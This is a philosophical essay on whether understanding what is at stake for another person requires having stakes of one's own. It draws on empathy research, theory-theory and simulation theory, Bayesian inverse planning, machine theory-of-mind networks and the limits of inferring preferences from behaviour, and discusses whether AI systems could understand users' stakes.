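# Whether understanding another agent's stakes requires having stakes of one's own

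## What the question asks

Understanding what is at stake for someone else means grasping what that person stands to gain or lose and why it matters to them. People who do this have stakes of their own, such as their health, the people they love and their plans. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much the understanding depends on having such stakes. Some think a creature to which nothing mattered could never understand what mattered to anyone else. Others think having stakes helps, but that a well-informed observer could manage without them. The question has become practical because people now bring their illnesses, debts and family troubles to AI systems, which on the usual view have nothing at stake.

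Suppose Mara asks an AI assistant to find her a cheap flight to Leeds on Friday. Earlier in the conversation, while asking about something else, she mentioned that her father has surgery there on Saturday morning. The cheapest ticket has a short connection late on Friday evening, with no later flight that night if she misses it. A direct flight costs more. Nothing in Mara's request rules out the cheapest ticket, and an assistant that only compared fares would book it. A friend who had heard the whole conversation would hesitate, because missing the connection could keep her from being with her father before the operation, which matters much more than the small saving.

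### Stakes, caring and feeling

A stake, in the original sense, is the money a gambler risks. The legal philosopher Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, uses the word to explain what interests are. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. (Feinberg admits that this definition is circular, because we already need some idea of an interest to say what counts as gaining or losing.) He calls health and enough money to live on welfare interests. They serve almost any aim a person might have, and health is good even for someone who does not want it. But a person has a stake in raising a family or finishing a book only because they want to, and would lose that stake if they stopped wanting to. An agent's stakes include whatever it stands to gain or lose in either way, through what it wants or through what is good for it.

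Mara's money is obviously at stake. Her father's health also counts among her stakes, even though it is his. Feinberg argues that a desire for another person's good can be so strong and durable that the other's good becomes part of one's own, so harming Mara's father also harms her. By contrast, a passer-by who sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger may be wretched about it and may do everything possible to help, from entirely unselfish motives, but still have lost nothing of their own.

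Mara has a concern that the passer-by lacks. Concern is a lasting disposition to attend to something, be moved by it and act for it because it matters to one. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring from merely wanting. Someone can idly want to flick away a crumb without minding if the desire disappears. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and regards letting the desire fade as a lapse.

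One can have an interest in something without caring about it. In Frankfurt's example, vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who could not have cared about them. But Frankfurt thinks vitamins mattered only because the Greeks cared about their health, and that nothing would be important to someone who cared about nothing. Moore (2023) goes further in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, claiming that sunlight and water are good for a plant even though it takes no interest in anything. Commenting on the essay, Richard Yetter Chappell objected that rain is "bad for" a laptop in the same way, and laptops have no welfare. Moore replied that a laptop is damaged only relative to what people want from it, while a plant's needs are its own. If Moore is right, a houseplant has stakes but understands nothing, so having stakes could be at most part of what it takes to understand another agent's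 stakes.

Caring is also different from feeling. Mara cares about her father even while she types in her passport number and feels only bored. It is harder to say whether anyone could care without ever feeling anything. May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, describes care as having two sides: the importance of the thing to the person, and a sense of loss when something threatens it. May asks whether the importance could exist without the sense of loss.

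### Mindreading and empathy

Mindreading is working out what another agent believes, wants or feels. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), knowing that Steve wants a banana and thinks the local shop has some lets you explain why he has left the house, predict where he is going and arrange to meet him there. Theorists disagree about how people do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* distinguishes theory-theory, which holds that people apply mostly tacit knowledge about minds, from simulation theory, which holds that they use their own minds as a model of the other person's.

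The assistant could use mindreading to work out that Mara wants to be at the hospital by Saturday morning and has probably not noticed how tight the connection is. But Mara can also have stakes she knows nothing about, as the Greeks did, and mindreading would not reveal those. For example, the hospital might admit its patients at six, which would make even the earliest Saturday flight too late. Understanding her stakes therefore requires knowing about airports and hospitals as well as about Mara.

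"Empathy" is a more troublesome word. Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, counts eight distinct states that researchers have called by that name. Three of them matter most for the present question:

- Cognitive empathy is representing another's feelings accurately, whether or not one shares them.
- Affective empathy is coming to feel something like what another feels because they feel it.
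- Empathic concern is being moved to help another for their sake.

A friend might see that Mara is frightened, or become frightened too, or feel sorry for her and offer to drive her to Leeds. None of these guarantees the others. A ticket tout can see how badly Mara needs to travel and use that to overcharge her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to produce sympathy, without any shared feeling. Sharing the feeling can also work against sympathy, when it overwhelms people and leaves them no attention for the person who is suffering.

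Batson also separates two questions that researchers have used empathy to answer, which are how one person knows what another is thinking and feeling, and why one person responds with care to another's suffering. He uses empathic concern to answer only the second. In his account, concern is a reaction to what one believes the other person's state to be, and that belief can be mistaken. If concern were only a reaction, it would come too late to help anyone understand that state. Someone who thinks that understanding requires concern therefore has to claim that concern also affects what a person notices before forming the belief.

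### Three grades of understanding

Suppose the assistant does warn Mara about the connection. Whether it understands what is at stake for her depends on how much we take "understand" to require.

The least demanding grade is predicting and acting well. The assistant flags the risk, offers the direct flight and expects Mara to be glad of it. One good warning is weak evidence, since a crude rule could produce it, such as avoiding late connections whenever the word "surgery" has come up. Varying the case is a better test. If the operation moves to the following Wednesday, the warning should become much milder. If Mara says that her father has asked her not to come until he is home, the assistant should stop treating Saturday morning as a deadline. Even success across many such variations would not satisfy everyone. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the wider debate, distinguishes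 ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if its behaviour is good enough, from model-based accounts, on which the same machine may lack understanding because it lacks the right internal representations.

A more demanding grade of understanding is being able to explain why the thing matters. "She might miss the surgery" explains little, since Mara is not performing the operation and her arriving at noon would make no difference to the surgeon. A proper explanation would mention that her father may be afraid, that there may be things she wants to say to him in case it goes badly, that a phone call is a poor substitute, and that the occasion will not happen again. A person can act well without being able to give any of this explanation. An experienced travel clerk, for example, may steer customers away from trouble by habit and have little to say when asked why.

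Understanding can also mean appreciating how much something matters to someone. A person could give the whole explanation fluently and still treat the missed morning as a nuisance, on a par with losing a window seat. They might be failing to rank the loss properly against money and convenience, or they might not know what such a loss is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related contrast in its discussion of cognitive empathy. Someone can correctly infer that a person is sad from knowing that the person has depression, but empathy usually suggests knowing the sadness somehow "from the inside".

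The answer depends on what it means to appreciate the weight of another agent's stakes. If it means just ranking things correctly, it will show in what the agent does, and it becomes part of predicting and acting well. If it means having a feeling, an agent without feelings fails by definition, and no argument about stakes is needed. In the interesting middle case, it means grasping how much something matters. This grasp is not itself a feeling, but an agent might be unable to get or keep it without feelings or cares of its own.

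### Four strengths of the requirement

The stakes requirement is the thesis that understanding another's stakes requires having stakes of one's own. Four people who might help Mara with her ticket illustrate its stronger and weaker versions.

Mara's brother has the same stake in their father's operation as she does. If understanding someone required sharing their stake, he could understand her, but nearly everyone else, including her closest friends, could not. That requirement is hard to believe as a general claim. Sharing the stake does not guarantee understanding, either. Her brother might wrongly assume that Mara, like him, would rather stay away until the operation is over.

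A travel agent who once sat through her own mother's operation has had a stake of the same kind. She would meet a like-stake requirement, even though the operation was years ago and may no longer trouble her. The clerk at the next desk is nineteen, has healthy parents and worries about the rent. He meets only an any-stake requirement, under which something must matter to him. An old friend of Mara's has never been through anything like this but cares a great deal about Mara. She meets a concern requirement, under which one must at least care about the person whose stakes one is trying to understand.

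A person can have the experience without the concern, or the concern without the experience. The brother may have fallen out with Mara years ago and not care how she fares, and the travel agent may be indifferent to her customers. The friend is concerned but lacks the experience.

The concern requirement is stricter than the any-stake requirement, although it sounds like the mildest of the four and in one way is, since it doesn't require a sick parent or any worries about oneself. Imagine a guardian angel with no body, needs or plans, who cares only about Mara. On Feinberg's account the angel has a stake, because a lasting desire for someone else's good gives one a stake in that good. Anyone concerned for Mara therefore has a stake in something, but many people have stakes without being concerned for her. An AI system that cared only about its users would be in the angel's position.

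The plausibility of the requirement also depends on the level of understanding in question. Some people who have never had a sick father could almost certainly predict Mara's reaction to a missed flight. It is much more plausible that appreciating what the morning means to her requires having feared for someone.

### The argument about machines

People who doubt that an AI system could understand what is at stake for its users often have something like the following in mind:

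1. Understanding what is at stake for another agent takes a certain capacity.
2. Nothing can have that capacity without having stakes of its own.
3. AI systems have no stakes of their own.
4. So AI systems cannot understand what is at stake for people.

This form of argument leaves the capacity unspecified. It could be using one's own mind as a model for others, sharing feelings, valuing things, being hurt, or caring, and step 2 needs a separate defence for each. "Stakes" also has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3. If the capacity requires only goals that can fail, showing that machines do not suffer would not show that they lack it. And if step 3 describes only today's systems, the conclusion should be that they do not understand, which is weaker than saying they cannot.

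Step 3 is open to dispute, though many people would readily grant it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games, states that users attribute empathy and concern to systems that have neither because of how they interpret what they read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems may well have wellbeing, and so something to lose. They mean language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning. In one simulated town, an agent whose written description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. On that view, the agent wanted to hold the party. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a ruined party would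 then be bad for the agent, whether or not it was conscious.

That argument is conditional, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not present it as conclusive. They acknowledge, for instance, that if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system that cannot be conscious would seem to have no desires. Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, rejects their conclusion and holds that a system must be conscious, or more exactly sentient, for anything to be good or bad for it.

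Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs*, report that language models behave as though some things were good for them and others bad, and that they try to end bad experiences when they can. Several independent measures of this "functional wellbeing" agree more closely in larger models. The study takes no position on whether the models consciously feel anything, as the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such states already exist and matter for safety, on the grounds that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing and the resulting state predicts how it will act. These findings make it harder to say that a model is indifferent to everything. Whether they reveal stakes depends on the question that divides Veit and his opponents, which more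 measurements of behaviour will not settle.

Even if Mara's assistant has stakes, they may not be the kind she needs. It could be averse to having its work rejected but have no concern for her. *Love for Believable AI* (2026) proposes a way to build something that at least looks like concern, a bias towards one user that draws on a stored history of the relationship. An assistant with this bias might ask a week later how the operation went. The paper treats the bias as a pattern of behaviour, distinct from the general ability to infer mental states, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. So step 3 could be false if it means that AI systems have no stakes, but true if it means that they have no concern for the people they serve.

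## Inferring what matters from knowledge and behaviour

Doctors can diagnose diabetes without having it, because they know what the disease does and can recognise its signs. Theory-theorists think people work out one another's wants in a similar way, by applying general knowledge about minds to what someone says and does. If a creature that wanted nothing could have that knowledge, it could work out what is at stake for Mara without any stakes of its own.

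### Laws about minds

The knowledge consists of rough laws connecting what people perceive, believe, want and do. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the law of the practical syllogism. If someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, they will, other things being equal, decide to do it. Mara wants to be at the hospital by Saturday morning and believes the direct flight will get her there, so she will probably book it. An observer who sees her pay extra for the direct flight can apply the law in reverse and conclude that she probably wants to arrive early.

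The law refers only to Mara's desires and beliefs. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare someone who uses such laws to an engineer who predicts how a new plane will behave from its specifications and a textbook on aerodynamics, which doesn't require the engineer to be able to fly. Unlike the engineer's knowledge, though, most people's knowledge of minds is tacit. They use it without being able to state it, much as they use the grammar of their own language.

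Someone who had never wanted anything could still learn what "wants" means in the law by learning what desires do, according to the philosopher David Lewis's account of desire, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lewis held that everyday platitudes about what causes desires and what desires cause together define a desire as whatever state has those causes and effects. Biologists similarly had the concept of a gene before they knew what genes were made of. Wilfrid Sellars had already suggested that people understand even their own minds through a theory they pick up from their culture, not by looking inward. If Sellars was right, having desires does not especially help anyone learn what a desire is.

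Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and others think that children build their theory of mind as scientists build theories, by forming hypotheses and revising them when predictions fail. Much of the debate concerns the false-belief task, in which a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave the room. Another puppet, Anne, then moves the toy. Three-year-olds often expect Sally to look where the toy is now, but from about the age of four, children expect her to look where she left it. Wellman thinks this change happens because children replace a theory in which beliefs simply copy the world with a better one, in which beliefs can misrepresent it.

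Nativists think that much of our theory of mind is innate. Alan Leslie proposed that a specialised mechanism for reading minds matures in a child's second year, and that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they struggle to suppress the answer that matches reality. In a 1985 experiment by Baron-Cohen, Frith and Leslie, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome passed the task, but only 20% of autistic children did, although their IQs were higher than those of the children with Down syndrome. The experimenters suspected a fault in the specialised mechanism. All these children presumably had wants, so having wants was not enough to pass. However, the task tests whether a child can follow someone's beliefs, and is weak evidence of whether the child can tell what matters to that person.

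Simulation theorists object that young children could hardly master anything so complicated, and that nobody has stated the laws accurately. Stich and Nichols answer both objections by comparing this knowledge to grammar. Children learn the grammar of their language at least as quickly, and linguists had not written a complete grammar of any language after decades of work, yet nobody concludes that speakers lack grammatical knowledge.

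The comparison makes theory-theory believable, but it leaves open how much children's own wants help them learn. A toddler who wants a biscuit and can't reach it learns something about wanting that a learner who wanted nothing would have to learn some other way. Theory-theorists claim only that someone who already has this knowledge can use it without wanting anything.

### Planning in reverse

The practical syllogism doesn't tell an observer how confident to be. Mara might have paid extra because she hates changing planes, or because she clicked on the wrong fare. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Someone who plans starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts with what the person did and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

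P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. Multiplying the two for each possible goal and scaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is how probable each goal is after the observer sees the action.

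The likelihood depends on how well people choose. In the model, they are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better option and make big mistakes less often than small ones. The number β sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best option. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better the first option is for someone with the goal in question.

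Suppose the direct flight costs £200 and lands at 18:00, the other costs £120 and lands at 23:30, and Mara buys the direct one. The observer starts by giving equal probability to price mattering most to her and to arrival time mattering most. On some scale of utility, the direct flight is worse for her than the other by 0.8 if price matters most, and better by 1.5 if arrival time does. With β set to 2, the calculation goes as follows.

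| What matters most | Prior | Advantage of the £200 flight (d) | Probability of choosing it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1 / (1 + e^1.6) ≈ 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Arrival | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95 | 0.85 |

One purchase has raised the probability that arrival matters most to Mara from 0.5 to about 0.85. A second purchase on the same terms would raise it to 0.97. If the cheap flight had sold out, buying the direct one would not have changed the probability, since she would have had to buy it either way.

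The prior also matters. An observer who knew about the operation might start at 0.9 and end at 0.98 after seeing the purchase. Another, who knew only that Mara was short of money, might start at 0.1 and end at 0.39 after seeing the same purchase.

A spreadsheet, which has no stakes, could do all this, but someone has to supply the numbers and the list of possible goals. A defender of the stakes requirement could say that only a person who had feared for a parent would think of putting 0.9 in the prior. A theory-theorist would reply that people usually want to be with their parents before an operation, and that an observer can know this just as it knows that planes are sometimes late. The calculation doesn't settle which of them is right. It also gives only a shallow explanation of what Mara did. To infer her father's fear and the things she wants to tell him, and not just that arrival matters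 most, the observer would need to start with far more detailed possibilities.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three letters, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. When the animation paused, the volunteers rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal. Their ratings depended partly on routes the alien had not taken. If the alien went round a wall that had a gap in it, the volunteers thought it less likely to be heading for the letter on the direct route through the gap. When the wall was solid, they inferred much less from the same path.

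The best version of the model, which allowed an alien to change its goal along the way, correlated with the volunteers' average ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that considered only the alien's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96. The difference came mostly from cases in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. The gap was much larger in a later experiment, in which another 23 volunteers watched aliens make several journeys, some with a regular detour, and predicted how each alien would travel from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops on the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, while an adapted version of the crude rule correlated at only 0.54. A shallow method can look like understanding when the case is easy, as it did with the assistant's warning to Mara.

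The volunteers had no wish to reach the letter B themselves, so they did not need to share a goal to recognise it. But they might not have recognised it if they had never had goals of their own. Baker and colleagues accept that their results also fit a simulationist reading, of the kind Robert Gordon would favour, in which people run their own planning in reverse.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent that is trying to climb a hill. So a program can represent one agent as wanting another to succeed, which is at least part of concern, without itself wanting either of them to succeed.

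### An observer that wants none of the prizes

Baker and colleagues wrote the rules of planning into their model. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead built a neural network, ToMnet, that had to learn how agents behave from records of their moves. The agents were simple programs moving around 11 by 11 grids with walls and four coloured objects. Reaching an object earned an agent a reward, and different agents got their largest rewards from different objects. ToMnet was given the agents' moves but not their rewards. It did not move around the grid itself, and it received no reward when an agent reached an object. Training adjusted its connections to improve its predictions.

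One part of the network condensed an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that described its character. Another summarised what the agent had done so far in the current grid. A third combined the two to predict the agent's next step and the object it would eventually take. Because ToMnet was trained on many agents, it learned how agents behave in general and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

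ToMnet learned which object an agent preferred and something about how much that object was worth to it. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for each step, so they generally took the nearest object. When shown an agent that went a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange one again from anywhere in a new grid. When shown an agent that took a green object by the shortest path, it predicted that the agent would generally take something nearby. An observer could similarly infer how much something matters to Mara from her willingness to pay another £80.

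The network also found a pattern the researchers had not known about. Some of the agents could see only the squares around them and had no memory. ToMnet sorted these agents into two types, and when the researchers compared its predictions for each, they saw that one type followed walls on its right and the other on its left.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief task. An agent saw its preferred object but went to another square first, and sometimes the objects swapped places while it was away. If the agent was too far away to see the swap, it returned to where the object had been. ToMnet could see the whole grid, including the swap, but still predicted that the agent would go to the object's old position, even when its training had included no swaps. It was less accurate about the limits of an agent's sight, and gave too much weight to changes the agent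 could not have seen.

Stich and Nichols count any stored body of information about a domain as a theory, including information in the connections of a neural network. By that standard, ToMnet had a theory of its agents and used it without sharing their goals. There is no obvious sense in which a wrong prediction was bad for ToMnet, so being trained to predict accurately does not clearly give it a stake. If being trained to reduce errors is enough to have a stake, every trained network meets the any-stake requirement, and the requirement gives no reason to doubt that machines can understand people.

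The agents' world was very simple. A few numbers defined what mattered to each agent, and the network could see the whole grid. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), ToMnet also needed a large amount of training data. Some of the agents were blind, and their movements gave no clue to which object they preferred, so the network had to make a general guess. Similarly, if Mara had no choice of flights, her booking would not show how much she wanted to be there.

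In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed the objects were, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour alone. ToMnet learned to do so, but the researchers doubted that the method would scale, because people rarely get such direct access to what others believe. They suggested that people might learn partly from access to their own minds, and proposed that future systems should draw on their own experience too. On this suggestion, one's own mind is a convenient source of examples, but the researchers left open whether information from other people would be enough without it.

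Later systems extended the approach to agents that interact. ToMnet+, a successor, inferred the social ties between agents and used them to predict whom an agent would turn to for support. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* reports an accuracy of over 80% for these predictions. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapted the design to teams, so that a single model could predict several kinds of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

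### Wanting something and planning badly

Suppose Mara had booked the £120 flight instead. She might not mind arriving late, or she might mind very much and have overlooked how tight the connection was. She has done the same thing so far in both cases, but in the first she has what she wants and in the second she may be about to lose it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can never settle what matters to a person. The paper describes a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to work out which p and R produced it. Any pair for which p(R)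 = π fits what the observer has seen.

Many pairs of planner and reward function fit any given behaviour. For example, a perfectly rational agent with reward R behaves identically in every situation to an anti-rational agent with reward −R. The anti-rational agent always does whatever is worst by its own reward function, and whatever is worst according to −R is best according to R. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, where π is the behaviour both pairs produce.

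The same thing happens in the formula for Mara's flights. The probability of her choice depends only on β multiplied by d, so reversing the sign of both leaves it unchanged. If Mara wanted to land as late as possible but reliably picked the option she liked least, she would still buy the direct flight with probability 0.95. The earlier inference that she cared about arriving early therefore depended on the assumption that β was positive.

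Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. This makes the problem worse than other gaps in what behaviour reveals. For example, behaviour can't show whether all of someone's rewards are twice as large, but doubling them all wouldn't change their preferences. Other uncertainties about a rational agent's rewards disappear when the observer sees it act in enough different environments.

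Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is hardly more complicated than the rational one, because its program is the same with two minus signs added. A preference for simpler explanations therefore gives an observer little reason to reject it.

Other bad explanations are among the simplest available. One is that the person has no preferences and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person wants to do whatever they do, so nothing they do is ever a mistake. Either can be written down with little more than a description of the person's behaviour, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these explanations are close to the simplest possible in any programming language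 that can express a few basic operations briefly.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these, because it would have to include how biased a person is and in what ways. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include the size of the distortion for each product. Even if this argument fails, the anti-rational twin is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity. It is about as simple as the true explanation but gives the opposite answer about what the person wants, so an assistant that chose it would try to get Mara to Leeds too late.

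An observer could learn more by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated that he is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from the code whether it was calculating the odds or studying Bob's manner. But the observer would have to know what the variables in the code stood for, and it is much harder to know what the corresponding parts of a human brain stand for.

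Inference is easier once the observer assumes something about how people plan. For several common assumptions, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which questions about a person's rewards remain open and how wrong the assumption can be before the inference fails. According to the paper, some ambiguity about rewards and some error in the assumptions will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to other ways of discounting the future, including hyperbolic discounting, which researchers think describes human choices better than the standard exponential model.

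### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People do seem able to infer what matters to others. A friend who saw Mara book the tight connection the night before her father's operation would probably think she had overlooked something, and most other people would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of getting it. They call these normative assumptions, and say people can't have learned them from observation alone.

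A defender of the stakes requirement can argue that our assumptions about other people come from our own case. Each of us knows firsthand what we want and how often we make mistakes, and we assume that other people are much like us. An observer that had never wanted anything would have no such example to start from.

But people are not very good judges of their own case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that their assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Inferring other people's values from one's own also requires an assumption that their behaviour alone can't confirm. Mara's brother, for example, wrongly assumes that she shares his wish to stay away.

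If nativists are right, the assumptions could also come from evolution, which may have built some of them into the human mind. They might then reflect what our ancestors wanted, but using them now would not require wanting anything. Engineers can also supply assumptions, as Baker and colleagues did when they built into their model the assumption that people are roughly rational. The theorem applies to every observer, whether or not the observer cares about anything, so even a loving friend could not infer what Mara wants from her behaviour without assuming something about how she plans.

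A machine can't learn all of the assumptions from what people say, because speaking is also behaviour. Asking Mara would often be the quickest way to find out whether she had noticed how short the connection was, and she might say that she hadn't. But an anti-rational Mara who wanted to arrive late, and who always chose the words that served her worst, could say the same thing. To learn anything from her words, the machine must already assume that people mostly mean what they say and have some idea of what they want. ToMnet's training relied on an assumption of this kind, because it treated the agents' reports as a correct guide to what they believed.

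So a machine cannot get every assumption from testimony. But if it starts with the single general assumption that most of what people say can be trusted, it can learn a great deal of detail. People often talk about what they are afraid of losing, which of their choices they regret, and which of their actions were mistakes. From this, the machine could learn that people generally want to see a parent before an operation, that they often misjudge connections, and that they would usually be grateful for a warning. It would also have to allow for disagreement. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so what the machine learned from one group might mislead it about another.

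A machine that learned this way would still depend on people with stakes, because its information about fear and regret would come from them. If nobody had ever cared about a parent, the machine could not learn why Mara wants to be in Leeds. This gives some support to the idea that understanding requires stakes, but the stakes could belong to the people the machine learned from.

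## Using one's own mind as a model of another's

The engineer in Stich and Nichols's comparison could also have built a model of the plane and watched how it flew. Simulation theorists think people understand one another in a similar way, but don't have to build a model because their own minds already work much like other people's. If they are right, a friend uses her own wants and fears to predict what Mara will do about her flight, and an observer without wants or fears couldn't predict it in this way.

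### Making someone else's decision

Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that when our brother is on the rack, we can't sense what he suffers and can only imagine what we would feel in his place. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed the modern version of this idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989.

Suppose the friend wants to predict which flight Mara will book. She first imagines that her own father has an operation on Saturday morning, that she wants to be there, and that the cheap flight has a tight connection. She feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into the system she uses to make her own decisions. The system runs offline, meaning it produces a decision but no action, so she chooses the direct flight without booking it. She then attributes that decision to Mara.

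She can also work backwards. If Mara has already booked, the friend can try out different beliefs and desires until she finds some that would have led her to book the same flight. Spaulding calls this retrodictive simulation in *Simulation Theory*.

The friend doesn't need a law about how people decide. Simulation theorists think it would be wasteful to store one, since her own decisions already conform to it. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry tries to state the law that would predict what someone does after losing a credit card. The law needs several nested clauses about what the person believes, desires and does not believe, and even then it holds only "probably". Most people would instead ask themselves what they would do if they lost a card.

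Only part of a simulation is pretence. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994) quotes an example in which Gordon imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself what to do. He has to imagine the footsteps, but he already finds the prospect of an intruder in the house awful, without consulting a list of things people find awful. Mara's friend likewise has to pretend that the operation is her own father's, but not that arriving too late would be terrible.

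Gordon calls methods like this "hot", because they use the observer's own motives, emotions and practical reasoning. A "cold" method infers some beliefs from others and makes no essential use of what the observer wants or feels. Theory-theory describes a cold method. If people could understand one another only by a hot method, the stakes requirement would be well supported.

There is good evidence that people reuse their own mental mechanisms in this way for visual imagery. For example, some patients with brain damage fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them, and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little direct evidence that imagined beliefs come from the mechanism that produces real ones. Simulation theorists argue that evolution would probably have reused an existing mechanism, since new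 ones take a lot of resources to build and maintain.

### What a simulator has to know

Simulation theorists disagree about how someone gets from a simulated state to a conclusion about another person. Goldman's account has three stages:

1. The friend simulates Mara's situation and ends up with a state of her own, such as imagined dread.
2. She introspects this state and recognises it as dread.
3. She judges that Mara feels dread.

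Goldman thinks introspection is something like an inner sense, which detects the neural properties of a state and classifies it. So the friend must be able to recognise dread in herself before she can attribute it to Mara by simulation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that if Goldman were right, we should expect to find creatures or patients who could introspect but could not read other minds, and that there don't seem to be any.

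Gordon thinks simulators don't need introspection. On his account, the friend imagines being Mara, as an actor becomes a character, rather than imagining herself in Mara's situation and then transferring the result. Within the pretence, "I" refers to Mara. To find out whether Mara believes the connection is tight, the friend asks, as Mara, whether it is. Gordon borrows this idea from Gareth Evans, who pointed out that we usually find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, you can tell whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield by thinking about the cities.

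Carruthers replies that this might work for beliefs, but it is hard to see how it would work for goals or fears, which matter most in understanding someone's stakes. Mara can't find out whether she is afraid just by asking whether the connection is tight. Gordon's account of how children learn to talk about desire suggests an answer. Small children first say "I want this one" to get the thing, not to report a state of mind, but what they say is generally true. Someone pretending to be Mara could express her wants in the same way, without first identifying them as wants. This answer makes self-knowledge less important, but the simulator must still be able to want things, at least in pretence.

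Heal gives simulation a narrower job. She thinks it works only where one thought leads to another in a way that makes rational sense. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will call by imagining that I have the same desire and belief. But if you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects on you by thinking through your reasons. I need to know what the drug does. (Taking it myself might tell me, but that would not be mental simulation.)

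On Heal's view, even a friend with stakes of her own needs theory to understand some of Mara's behavior. Simulation can show her why Mara would pay more to arrive early. To understand why Mara might overlook the tight connection, she may need to know how a week of bad sleep affects attention, because tiredness does not give anyone a reason to misread a timetable.

### Starting from a shared world

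A simulator's own beliefs and desires often differ from the other person's. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon considers three ways of handling this difference. The simulator could set aside all their own beliefs and desires and start from nothing, keep them all, or keep them by default and change them where necessary.

He rejects the first two with the example of someone who steps around a puddle. A simulator who started from nothing would throw away useful information, since the other person has probably seen the puddle too and also wants dry feet. One who kept everything could never understand anyone different from themselves. Gordon chooses the third option, which he compares to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the previous one and the system stores only the changes.

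Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, develops this into a general account of how people understand each other. The default includes both facts and valences, the ways things attract or repel us. Gordon thinks the brain at first codes valences in an "agent-neutral" way, without marking them as mine or yours. The puddle is simply there, and is something to avoid. On this account, Mara's friend sees missing the operation as simply awful, and takes it for granted that Mara is acting in a world where it is awful. The friend doesn't first notice that she herself would hate to miss it and then infer that Mara would too.

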